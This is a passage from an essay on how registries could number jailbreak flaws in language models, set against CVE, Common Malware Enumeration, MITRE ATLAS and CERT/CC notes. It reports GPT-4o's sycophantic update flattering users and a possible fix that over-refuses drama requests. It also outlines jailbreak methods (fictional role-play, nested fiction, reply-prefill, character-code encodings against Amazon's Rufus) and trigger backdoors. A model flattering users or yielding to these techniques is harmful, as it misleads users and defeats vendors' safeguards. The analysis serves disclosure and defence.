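Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined a case in which 57,044 crashing inputs looked distinct because each made the program run a different combination of its code, but they came from nine bugs. Grouping the inputs by which functions were running at the moment of the crash still left 595 groups, and this method can also put two different bugs in one group. Herter (2025), in *GPTrace*, tested a newer method on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs. The inputs belonged to only 50 known groups.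 The method uses a language model to turn crash data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the data are similar, and it grouped the crashes better than earlier methods.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* counted nine bugs by checking which repair to the program stopped each input from crashing it. This is close to the CVE program's test of whether flaws can be fixed independently. Retraining a language model may only make a failure rarer, so it doesn't sort prompts into clear groups the way those repairs sort inputs.

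A registry can avoid much of this by filing prompts in batches. One record from AVID (2026), a public registry of AI flaws, covers an automated scanner's test of an earlier Kimi model with one set of jailbreak prompts. In that test, 100 of 256 results passed. Because the figure covers the whole test, a vendor can't use it to identify which prompts got through.

### Why similarity can't settle duplicates

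An obvious remedy is to give nearly identical prompts the same identifier. *Do Anything Now* (2023) grouped 1,405 jailbreak prompts this way. It scored every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It then linked the pairs whose similarity was above a cutoff and used an algorithm to find closely linked groups. The algorithm found 131 groups, and about nine in ten of them contained fewer than nine prompts.

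Such groups are useful for studying how jailbreaks spread, but much less useful for deciding which reports describe the same flaw, because sameness has to be transitive. If reports 1 and 2 describe the same flaw, and reports 2 and 3 do too, then reports 1 and 3 must describe the same flaw. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026), which concerns duplicate records in databases, states this condition and a second one: if 1 and 2 are the same and 2 and 3 are different, then 1 and 3 are different. Both conditions have to hold before anyone can sort the reports so that each belongs to exactly one group.

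Closeness in wording isn't transitive. Suppose that the three refund prompts are identical apart from these phrases:

- Stage play: "perform a scene from our stage play"
- Rehearsal: "rehearse a scene from our play"
- Radio drama: "rehearse a scene from our radio drama"

Suppose the distance between two prompts is the number of words someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and the cutoff is two.

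| Pair | Distance in words | Within the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Stage play and rehearsal | 2 | Yes |
| Rehearsal and radio drama | 2 | Yes |
| Stage play and radio drama | 3 | No |

The registry now has to decide how to group the rehearsal. If it joins every pair within the cutoff, all three reports get one identifier, even though the stage play and the radio drama are too far apart to match. If it requires every pair in a group to match, the rehearsal can go with either of the others but not both, and the distances give no reason to prefer one. If it compares each new report only with the first report under each identifier, the number of identifiers depends on the order of arrival. The radio drama gets a second identifier if the stage play comes first, but all three reports share one if the rehearsal does.

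Raising the cutoff to three fixes this example, but a fourth wording can bring the problem back. If the registry joins chains, any cutoff of one word or more allows a series of small edits to connect any two texts, as long as someone reports the steps in between. A person is unlikely to report those steps, but a program that searches for jailbreaks by making small edits might produce many of them. A cutoff of zero restores the strict rule, under which a typo creates a new flaw.

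Small edits can also change a prompt's meaning. If the customer asks about a "full-price" coat instead of a "sale" coat, only one word is different, but the assistant's promise is correct because the shop does give refunds on full-price coats.

Comparing meanings instead of words would help with translations, but any similarity measure with a cutoff can form chains. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a series of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the one before it, with no obvious place to divide the series.

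Joining chains of matches can do severe damage in practice. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes three restaurant records with the name "Sakura Sushi", where joining chains merged a restaurant in Portland with one in Seattle that the software had never compared directly. On two large datasets, common values linked unrelated records into enormous groups, and F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.540 to 0.000 on one and from 0.667 to 0.002 on the other.

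The same work offers a partial fix. The software first groups each record with its single best match. Before merging two of the resulting groups, it compares up to three typical records from each, and it blocks the merger if any pair scores too low or breaks a fixed rule. For restaurants, the rule could be that both addresses must be in the same city. A registry of prompts would need a comparable fact that shows two flaws are different however similar the wording is, and the prompts alone don't supply it.

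A cutoff can still work well if the reports fall into tight groups with wide gaps between them, as *Query Answering under Matching Dependencies for Data Cleaning* (2011) points out. Prompts that people copy from one another and alter slightly may form such groups. Machine-made variants are more likely to fill the gaps. Similarity is probably best used to give a reviewer a short list of possible duplicates, with another test to decide whether they are the same.

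### Common Malware Enumeration

Anti-virus companies once tried to agree on shared identifiers for malware, which changed almost as easily as prompts do. Each company had its own names for viruses and worms. One worm was Bagle.BE to Panda and W32/Bagle-AU to Sophos (Seltzer, 2008, *CME RIP*). In the spring of 2004, new variants of several worms appeared within a couple of days, and network administrators struggled to work out whether they were protected (Kuo and Beck, 2005, *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*).

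MITRE and the US government's computer emergency team responded with Common Malware Enumeration, which began assigning numbers in 2005. A participating company uploaded a sample of the malware, and an automated system returned a number and sent the sample to the other participants. The system then paused automatic numbering for two hours so that people could decide whether further submissions were the same threat. One number covered a whole threat, however many files it involved. The Nimda worm, for instance, spread through emails, web pages and attacks on servers, all of which would have shared one number.

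The hardest part was deciding when two threats were the same. *The CME Process* (Beck, 2006), a draft of the rules, starts by requiring a new number for "any byte difference in the code", then makes exceptions. Differences that the malware generates at random, such as an email's subject line, don't count. Neither does packing, which compresses or disguises a file without changing what it does. Programs built with the same construction kit get separate numbers if their code differs, and the kit gets a number too. But the draft also allows many minor variants to share a number, as with CME-540, which covered dozens of programs that exploited one flaw in Windows.

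These rules carry over to prompts fairly directly. A randomly generated subject line corresponds to a slot in a template, and packing corresponds to putting a request into code. But the three refund prompts would get three numbers if people had written them and one if a program had picked the type of performance at random, even though the shop's assistant makes the same mistake in both cases.

The list stayed short. It had about 23 numbers in late September 2005, according to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A*. Seltzer found that it had 39 by May 2008, and that the newest dated from January 2007. A researcher at the anti-virus company Kaspersky told Seltzer that the company was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day.

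MITRE retired the list that year. Its *Archive* explains that malware had shifted since late 2006 from widespread outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common names. Seltzer also blamed the timing, because confusion is worst in the first hours of an outbreak, before anyone knows whether it is big enough to deserve a number, and the crisis is probably over by the time a number is useful.

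Others thought the problem was grouping samples at all. Maggi (2011) writes that tying a set of different specimens to one threat "proved to be unfeasible", and that malware authors had begun to use kits and take code from each other, so a sample could have several ancestors. David Harley of the security company ESET had already argued that the sheer number of samples had ended the "one detection per variant" model, in a paper he summarizes in *cfet paper added to white papers page* (Harley, 2009). A single detection rule might catch many variants, and companies identified a sample exactly only when they needed to, according to *malware classification and the lovely bones* (Harley, 2010).

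Common Malware Enumeration is an imperfect precedent because it never tried to number every sample. It numbered major outbreaks, which later became less common. A registry of prompts could likewise number only texts that are widely used or unusually effective. The text that worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro would qualify as unusually effective. The three refund prompts wouldn't qualify, and the people who reported them would still have no way to find out that they were describing the same problem.

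### Publishing the prompt

Attackers can use any prompt that testers can replay. How dangerous this is depends on the model and on what the prompt obtains. A company that serves a model itself can filter out a published text, though not every rewording of it. It can't do anything about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Struppek and colleagues warn that sharing one fixed text can allow lasting misuse of such a model. Publishing the stage-play prompt is less dangerous to a shop than publishing a prompt that gets help with a chemical weapon is to the public.

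A registry can publish the identifier and a general description while keeping the prompt private. Common Malware Enumeration did this with malware samples. Participants encrypted the samples so that only other members of a trusted group could open them, and the submission server passed them on without storing them. Members could examine the samples, and the public got a number, a description and a date. But someone has to decide who belongs to such a group, and researchers outside it can't check a vendor's claim that a prompt no longer works.

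A registry could also publish a hash of the prompt. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. Two vendors could compare hashes to learn whether they had received the same prompt, without showing it to each other. A researcher could publish a hash today and reveal the prompt next year, which would prove that the text hadn't changed.

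But nobody can replay a hash, so the regression test is lost to everyone who doesn't already have the prompt. Hashing also makes near-duplicates impossible to spot. Changing a single character gives a completely different string, so the "stage play" and "radio drama" prompts look unrelated. Even a straight apostrophe in place of a curly one hides a match. The registry could standardize punctuation and spacing before hashing, but that wouldn't help with a paraphrase.

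The hidden system message also complicates hashing. A customer can hash only the text they can see, while the shop can hash the full prompt, so the two hashes won't match unless everyone agrees on what to leave out. A hash also doesn't always keep a prompt secret. If most of the text comes from a well-known template, an attacker can fill the slots with likely words and hash each result until one matches.

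## The attack technique as the unit

If the identifier named the technique, the three theatrical refund reports would share an identifier. Nobody would need to compare their wording, and a translation or a corrected typo wouldn't count as a new flaw. But somebody would have to decide what counts as the same technique.

### How finely to divide techniques

The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has a single number, AML.T0054, for all jailbreaks of language models. The entry describes nine common strategies, including persona switching, fiction, gradual escalation and translation, but none has its own number. MITRE numbers the subdivisions of some other techniques. For example, tampering with an AI agent's memory has its own number under the one for tampering with the agent's context.

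AML.T0054 covers both the refund play and retraining or editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. A vendor told only that its model is vulnerable to AML.T0054 learns almost nothing, because nearly every model is vulnerable to it.

Named methods, such as fiction, are one level down. MITRE lists role-play and fiction as separate strategies, but the refund play uses both, because the assistant takes the part of a clerk in a play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts 50 strategies into seven families and puts impersonation and fiction in the same one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, also has seven types but divides the field differently. One type is for attacks in which another language model writes or refines the prompts, so the refund play's type could depend on whether a person or a model wrote it.

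The finest division gives each combination of methods its own identifier. A play in which the clerk has to answer in French would have a different identifier from a play in English. The nine strategies in ATLAS make 36 pairs and 511 combinations of any size, even ignoring order. With that many identifiers, two people who found much the same thing would often get different ones.

### One note for two techniques

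The coordination center CERT/CC has tried giving attack techniques their own numbers. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025), covers two jailbreaks that different people had reported and gives them the suffixes .1 and .2. The first, which its reporter named "Inception", places one fictional scenario inside another. The second has the model discuss how it should not answer a request. The note lists eight services as affected by the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the same services except Meta's assistant as affected by the second. Nearly the same wording worked on several models, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a "systemic weakness".

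The shared number let CERT/CC coordinate the reports. It contacted seven vendors about the same problem, so the reporters didn't have to fill in a different form for each. The suffixes let CERT/CC record a vendor's status separately for each technique. Anyone who later found the nested-fiction trick on a ninth service could cite VU#667211.1 without publishing a prompt.

Only DeepSeek, of the seven vendors in CERT/CC's table, had sent a statement by publication. CERT/CC marked the other six "Unknown" for both techniques. Five of the vendors had 50 days between CERT/CC's first contact and publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both techniques, but the vendor table has no entry for Microsoft.

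DeepSeek's status for the first technique is "Not Affected", although CERT/CC lists its service among those affected. DeepSeek argued that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reporter's example were the model's inventions and that no real information had leaked, so it considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, and it said it would keep improving the model's protections.

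With ordinary software, "not affected" usually means that the attack doesn't work on the product, as with the two programs that withstood HTTP/2 Rapid Reset. DeepSeek used it to mean that it doesn't count this kind of problem as a vulnerability. A DeepSeek user who saw only the status would probably think the jailbreak had failed. A status field for techniques would need to separate "it doesn't work here" from "it works, but we don't call it a vulnerability".

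The note also doesn't establish whether the flaw has been fixed. In the solutions section, CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". But the note includes only DeepSeek's statement, which doesn't describe a completed change. It gives no model versions, success rates or test for confirming a fix. Someone who tried the original wording today and got a refusal couldn't tell whether the vendor had stopped the technique from working, blocked that text or replaced the model for other reasons.

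The scope of VU#667211.1 is also unclear. CERT/CC's overview describes the first jailbreak as asking the model to imagine a fictitious scenario, which would cover the refund play. The fuller description also requires a second scenario inside the first, which would exclude the play. If the customer had asked for a play in which the clerk rehearses another play, the refund report would fit both descriptions.

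CERT/CC may soon handle more reports of this kind. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, the reporting system FLARE-AI can now send flaw reports to the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

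### When everyone is affected

An earlier CERT/CC note, VU#425163 from March 2020, covered far more than a single technique. It applies to machine-learning models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to make mistakes. For example, specially made eyeglass frames cause a facial recognition system to confuse one person with another, and stickers on a closed road made a Tesla change lanes.

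Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent, so a list of affected products would have included nearly every product that uses neural networks to classify things. CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none, because the warning didn't describe a specific instance of the problem. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended training models on examples of attacks, which makes them harder to fool, and warned that this doesn't guarantee safety.

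Later that year, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), including three of the note's four authors, asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning had CVE numbers. They saw no clear line of communication between researchers who study attacks on algorithms and the people who run the affected systems, and they hoped the numbers would help the two groups communicate.

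CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for numbering a flaw in an algorithm. It covers MD5, a hash function for which attackers can find two inputs with the same hash. Any protocol that relies on a broken algorithm inherits the weakness, and so does any program that follows the protocol. Spring and colleagues point out that giving a protocol its own number makes it clear that the protocol's designer or the standards body responsible for it has to fix the flaw.

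A jailbreak technique has no such owner. A program's developer can replace MD5 with another hash function, but no vendor chose to include the theater trick in its model, and no standards body can withdraw it. The CVE program's rule for shared specifications depends on whether the specification can be used securely, but the refund play, like phishing and unlike MD5, involves no specification.

A CERT/CC number also has less practical force than a CVE number. Spring and colleagues explain that CERT/CC's notes can cover problems outside the CVE program's scope. In 2020 the US National Vulnerability Database accepted only flaws with CVE numbers, and in practice federal agencies had to patch only flaws in that database. VU#667211 includes no CVE number, so an organization that tracks flaws by CVE number could easily miss it.

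### Where three catalogs draw the line

Mozilla runs a bug bounty program for generative AI called 0DIN, which pays researchers for new flaws and later publishes many of them. An index on its website lists 31 disclosures, 29 of them titled as affecting multiple models. Most name a narrow "tactic". Four of the tactics have some form of the word "forensic" in their names: a training scenario, a court persona, a field guide and an analysis of logs. A vendor might reasonably see these as the single technique of pretending the request is part of a criminal investigation. A bounty program has reason to divide them more finely, because it has to decide whether a submission is new enough to pay for.

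0DIN connects its narrow records through tags. Its *Taxonomies Tab* explains that each tag has three levels, from a broad category through a strategy to a specific technique, and that a report can have several tags. The three refund reports could therefore stay separate and still appear together in a search. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, the levels come from a study of people who try to break language models. They therefore reflect how attackers think about their work, which may not match how vendors would group the repairs.

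Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, publishes a database with its own "LMVD" numbers. One entry, *Prompt-Based Jailbreak Taxonomy* (2025), puts four attack methods under a single number because one research paper described them all. Two of the methods target chatbots and two target image generators. The entry's list of tested models is empty, although its description names seven families of language models and three image generators. An entry like this helps readers find the paper, but a vendor that blocked one of the four methods couldn't report that by citing the number.

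Dividing entries by paper can also produce a narrow entry, such as Promptfoo's *CoT Prefix Jailbreak*, which covers one method. Promptfoo states in both entries that the number is an internal research identifier, not a CVE number.

The strictest divisions come from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Its taxonomy, announced in February 2026, covers single-message jailbreaks. It sorts them by "mechanism", meaning how they manipulate the model, and requires each attack to go in exactly one category at the lowest level. It splits groups by fixed rules, so two people who follow them should put the same attack in the same category.

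| Catalog | What one label covers | A prompt that combines two methods |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | All jailbreaks | Keeps the same number |
| 0DIN | One narrow tactic, usually on several models | Gets one record with several tags |
| Promptfoo | Methods from one research paper | Depends on the paper |
| MLCommons | One mechanism | Goes under one mechanism |

These choices suit the catalogs' purposes. A benchmark needs categories that don't overlap, so that it doesn't count any attack twice. A search tool works better with several tags per attack, because someone looking for role-play attacks also wants the ones that also use translation.

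But the differences support the objection that the boundaries are arbitrary. MLCommons uses "mechanism" to describe what the attacker does to the prompt. Zhou, Sun and Meng criticize existing taxonomies in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* for concentrating on methods of manipulation and neglecting the underlying mechanisms. Someone who sorted attacks by what goes wrong inside the model might group role-play with translation, or split role-play into two categories.

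A shared label needs people to apply it consistently more than it needs a natural boundary. CWE's boundaries between kinds of software mistake are also partly a matter of convention, and people still find its numbers useful. This argument works as long as the boundaries don't change, but MLCommons plans to revise its taxonomy periodically as new attacks appear. A label would therefore have to include the taxonomy's version, or the same name could cover different attacks in different years.

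### How well techniques transfer

A warning to every vendor makes sense only if a technique that works on one model is likely to work on others. Zou and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for strings of text that broke open-weight models and found that these also worked on commercial models they hadn't used in the search. The success rate was 66% on Google's PaLM 2 but 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

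Later measurements are just as uneven. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, tested one technique on 11 models from four providers. The technique abuses a feature of some developer interfaces that lets the caller write the start of the model's reply. The interface blocked the attack on three models, and every model whose interface accepted the text was at least partly vulnerable. The highest success rate was 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

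The narrow Promptfoo entry describes an attack on the same feature with much higher success rates: 83.85% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 93.46% on DeepSeek V3.2 and 96.5% on the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. The two attacks insert different kinds of text and were tested on different models, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A registry could sensibly put both under one identifier, but no single figure would then describe how well the technique works, because each rate applies to a particular way of carrying it out against a particular model.

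Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, and reported results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. On the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average rise was about 21 percentage points.

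If all eight systems count equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have become about half a point safer under attack, on average. Three of them did give fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the models may really be robust, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the automated judges may have made mistakes. The models may also have recognized the style of a jailbreak and refused because of it.

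The last possibility matters when deciding whether to close an identifier, because a vendor could stop the refund play by making its assistant refuse anything that looks like theater, including a drama teacher's request for help with a scene set in a shop.

Techniques also become less effective over time without disappearing. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that every generative AI web product it tested was open to jailbreaks, most of them to several strategies. Storytelling was among the most effective single-message methods. "Do anything now", an older method in which the model plays a character without rules, had become less successful.

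A technique identifier is a good reason for a vendor to run tests, but a user can't tell from it whether a product is exposed.

### When methods combine

Suppose a customer asks for the refund scene in French and the assistant makes the forbidden promise. The cause could be the theater technique, the translation or the combination. *SoK* files such attacks by their "dominant mechanism", but you can't tell from the prompt alone which part caused the failure.

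One test that can help is to send four versions of the request, 200 times each: with neither method, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Version | Failures, first outcome | Failures, second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0 |
| Play only | 12 | 0 |
| French only | 0 | 0 |
| Play in French | 13 | 20 |

In the first outcome, the French has no effect that the test can detect, so the report belongs with the other theatrical ones. In the second, neither method has any visible effect alone, but together they work 10% of the time. The combination should then have its own identifier, because a vendor that tested the two methods separately could miss it.

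This rule would keep the number of identifiers well below 511, since only combinations that do something new would get one. But testing each pair takes 800 tries, and the result may differ between models. Vendor A's model could produce the first outcome and vendor B's the second. The registry would then have to create an identifier for the combination because of vendor B, even though vendor A would learn nothing new from it. Reasonable people could also disagree about outcomes in between, such as 12 failures for the play alone and 24 for the play in French.

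The 0DIN approach avoids the test by tagging the report with both techniques. This works for searching, but it makes it harder to close a flaw. If vendor A retrains its model so that plays in English no longer work, the report about the French play still has the theater tag. Someone has to decide whether that report reopens the theater flaw or counts only as a translation flaw.

### Whether a technique can close

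When an attack technique consists of writing a scene in a play, there will always be another way to write the scene. A vendor can test thousands of scenes without showing that the next one will fail, so an identifier for the technique might stay open forever. Users would learn to ignore it, and vendors would have little reason to work on a flaw they could never mark as fixed.

An identifier can be useful even if it is never closed. Phishing has had a number in ATT&CK for years, and nobody expects MITRE to declare it fixed. The identifier can stay open while each vendor's status changes, and VU#667211 already allows a separate status for each vendor and technique. To make that status meaningful, CERT/CC would need to add the date or model version, the success rate and the test used to measure it. The test should use new wordings that the vendor hasn't seen.

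Some techniques can be blocked entirely on a given service. If a vendor's interface stops letting callers write the start of the model's reply, every attack that needs this feature fails on that service, whatever its wording. The fix is a change to ordinary software, and anyone can check it with one request. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because users can run those models themselves and control the interface.

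Encodings are an intermediate case. A February 2025 notice from 0DIN describes a jailbreak that got past the safeguards of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by writing requests as numeric character codes. The record, 0xF48A25FC, covers one tactic and one product, and Amazon addressed the problem. A filter can recognize a particular code fairly reliably. But 0DIN's index also has records for hexadecimal and amino acid encodings, and a filter for one code won't necessarily catch another. If the identifier had covered all encodings, Amazon couldn't have closed it so easily.

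The theater technique is harder to block because no simple filter separates the forbidden requests from ordinary ones about plays. The shop's most practical fix may be to check every reply for a refund promise before the customer sees it. This would stop the play, the French version and many other tricks, including ones nobody has named. It would also catch a promise made to a customer who had simply asked for a refund, a failure that involves no attack technique.

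## The model version as the unit

A shop that checks every reply for refund promises protects its own customers, but the next shop to use vendor A's model still has to find out whether that model has the problem. That shop could look it up if each identifier named a flaw in a particular model version, as a CVE record names a flaw in particular versions of a product. If vendor A's replacement also fails, it could get its own identifier or be added to the earlier version's record.

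The model version suits two of the uses of a CVE number fairly well, because customers choose among versions and vendors replace them. A company could compare a list of flawed versions with the models it uses, and a vendor could point to a later version that passes an agreed test. But people use the word "model" for several different things.

### Weights, snapshots, products and systems

The most exact meaning of "model version" is a specific set of weights. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can hash its files, and changing a single number in them changes the hash.

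A dated snapshot is a name that a vendor promises to keep attached to one set of weights. For example, "gpt-4-0613" is OpenAI's GPT-4 as of June 13, 2023. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't check the promise by hashing them and have to trust the vendor. A product name, such as GPT-4, can cover several snapshots, and a deployed system often has no public name, only a description such as "the assistant on the coat shop's website".

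Even specialists mix up product names and model versions. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* has the product name in its title, but the company tested a release called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The digits presumably mean August 13, three months after FAR.AI published its jailbreak tests of V4-Pro. A reader who relies on the product name could easily combine findings about two different sets of weights.

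The CVE Program's usual way of naming products suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software, participants must identify a product by its repository or download and should give the affected range of released versions. An open-weight model can be identified by its download, but the customers who reported the refund flaw in a hosted model had only a website and a date.

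### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE numbers should rarely be assigned to models. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

It starts by defining a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This leaves out the part of the CVE program's definition about security policies. Including that part still wouldn't make every behavioral flaw a vulnerability, because an assistant that grants a forbidden refund on a coat breaks a sales policy but probably not a security policy. Revealing a secret key would count under either definition.

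NVIDIA then sorts the CVE numbers proposed for models into three groups: flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, supply chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviors such as memorizing training data or failing under adversarial prompts. It is clearly right about the serving software. Some weight file formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. Converting the file to a safe format removes the danger without changing what the model has learned, so the CVE number should go to the software or the format.

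The statistical behaviors are a harder case. NVIDIA compares them to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts private data one bit at a time from a website that inserts visitors' text into database queries without checking it. The database answers every query correctly, and the mistake is in the website. NVIDIA writes that a jailbroken model likewise "applies its parameters as trained", and that the application is at fault for not detecting or limiting the attack.

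For the refund play this works fairly well, since the shop can check replies before the customer sees them. But nobody has a method for language models as reliable as the standard one for preventing SQL injection, which keeps a website visitor's text separate from the commands. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of tokens. And if an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, the only surrounding application is the attacker's, so the only defense is whatever resistance the vendor trained into the weights.

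The phrase "as trained" is also ambiguous. If a vendor trains a model to refuse help with chemical weapons, a jailbreak makes the model fail to do what the vendor intended. If "as trained" means only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly, no set of weights could ever be flawed, including the poisoned ones for which NVIDIA makes an exception.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE number:

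- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it, or would the number just restate a kind of attack that works on all models?

It answers no to both in almost all cases. The question about uniqueness confuses how widespread a flaw is with whether it is worth numbering. A flaw can be widespread and still worth numbering, as HTTP/2 Rapid Reset was. "Works on all models" can also hide large differences. The attack strings that Zou and colleagues tested in 2023 succeeded on PaLM 2 about 30 times as often as on Claude 2, which would have mattered to anyone choosing between them.

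NVIDIA has a better point when it says that CVE numbers are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, since a record can't list "fixed" versions of a model without an agreed threshold and test.

Deliberately poisoned training data is the exception. An attacker adds examples that create a backdoor in the model, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. NVIDIA accepts that such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking", because the compromise is reproducible and belongs to specific weight files. NVIDIA adds that checking where data and weights come from is often a better tool.

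None of those reasons depends on the attacker's intent. Suppose a model accidentally learned to reveal its system message whenever a rare phrase appeared in its input. Its users would need the same warning, and they could identify the file just as easily. The exception makes more sense if it covers any flaw with a reliable trigger in one identifiable set of weights, regardless of the flaw's cause.

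### A flaw that came with one update

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, is a real case for testing NVIDIA's questions. OpenAI updated it on April 25, 2025, and it became much more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on April 28, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and a longer follow-up.

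This case fits the second half of NVIDIA's question about uniqueness well. The flaw had a start date, the previous version was noticeably better, and going back to it worked. A shared name would have helped companies that noticed odd replies that weekend realize they were all seeing the same problem. But the update exposed no data and took no service down, so it fails the question about security. That is a good reason to keep it out of the CVE program, though a name would still be useful to people outside the program.

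Even here, the flaw was unique to the version only in degree. Other models flatter people too, as did earlier versions of GPT-4o, so a record would have to give the rates of flattery for the old and new versions, measured by the same procedure.

It would also have to rely on dates, because users saw the name "GPT-4o" before, during and after the episode. OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored the old weights, so there were two flawed deployed systems within a few days, probably with different rates of flattery.

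### What vendors and the CVE program number now

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its assignment policy of November 20, 2025 excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so it isn't denying that they are vulnerabilities in some sense, but it asks people to report them through separate channels.

The policy also generally excludes flaws on OpenAI's own servers, even ordinary security flaws. OpenAI assigns numbers mainly for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to fix. This makes some sense, because people who have installed a program need to know when to update it, while OpenAI can repair ChatGPT without their help.

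By the same logic, users of OpenAI's open-weight models have the most use for a warning, because they can't count on OpenAI to repair copies they have already downloaded. But the policy excludes jailbreaks of these models too.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. It found that 36% offered no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

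Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced CVE numbers for flaws in its cloud services, and the company now publishes some for flaws it has already fixed and that require no action from customers. Two vendors could therefore have the same security flaw in their hosted assistants, but only one would give it a number. Comparing the vendors by counting CVE records would mostly measure their policies.

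The CVE program has been working on guidance for AI since 2024. Its AI working group began as a few extra meetings, and that August the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the program, asked for a charter so it could vote on making the group official. By January 2025, a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE numbers was in progress (CVE Board minutes, January 8, 2025). By the end of April, the group had a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal for adding AI tags to records (CVE Board minutes, April 30, 2025).

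The group presented a draft to the CVE Board on October 1, 2025. According to the minutes, the draft mainly covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model will read, and bugs in the software that unpacks model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members wanted a more precise line between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and they discussed whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post. The notes from the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI don't mention the playbook.

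*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) counted how many AI flaws already have CVE numbers. Maugeri had AI agents sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, too many to read by hand. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticized the proposal. The categories were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for traditional vulnerabilities in the software and components behind AI systems, and "Adversarial AI" for attacks on the AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency.

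| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-relevant records thus concern the kind of flaw that NVIDIA thinks deserves a number. The count of adversarial records is sensitive to small error rates because these records are so rare. If the agents wrongly put one in 200 of the other records into that category, about 640 of the 670 would be mistakes. Short descriptions also make the sorting harder, and Maugeri recommends giving the system full advisories and other outside sources in future work.

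Maugeri found that adversarial records had become more common since 2024 and that parts of the NIST taxonomy had few examples. The gaps could mean that those attacks are rare, or that authorities decline to assign them numbers, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks.

### A spam filter and an office assistant

CVE-2019-20634 is an early record about an attack on a machine-learning model. Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers. Researchers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model that produced them. An attacker could study the copy to learn how to write emails that would score well.

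MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a", though its description names "Proofpoint Email Protection through 2019-09-08". That date seems to come from the DerbyCon security conference, where the researchers presented their work, rather than from a change to the filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) assigns the weakness type "Incorrect Comparison", an odd choice for a filter that revealed too much information.

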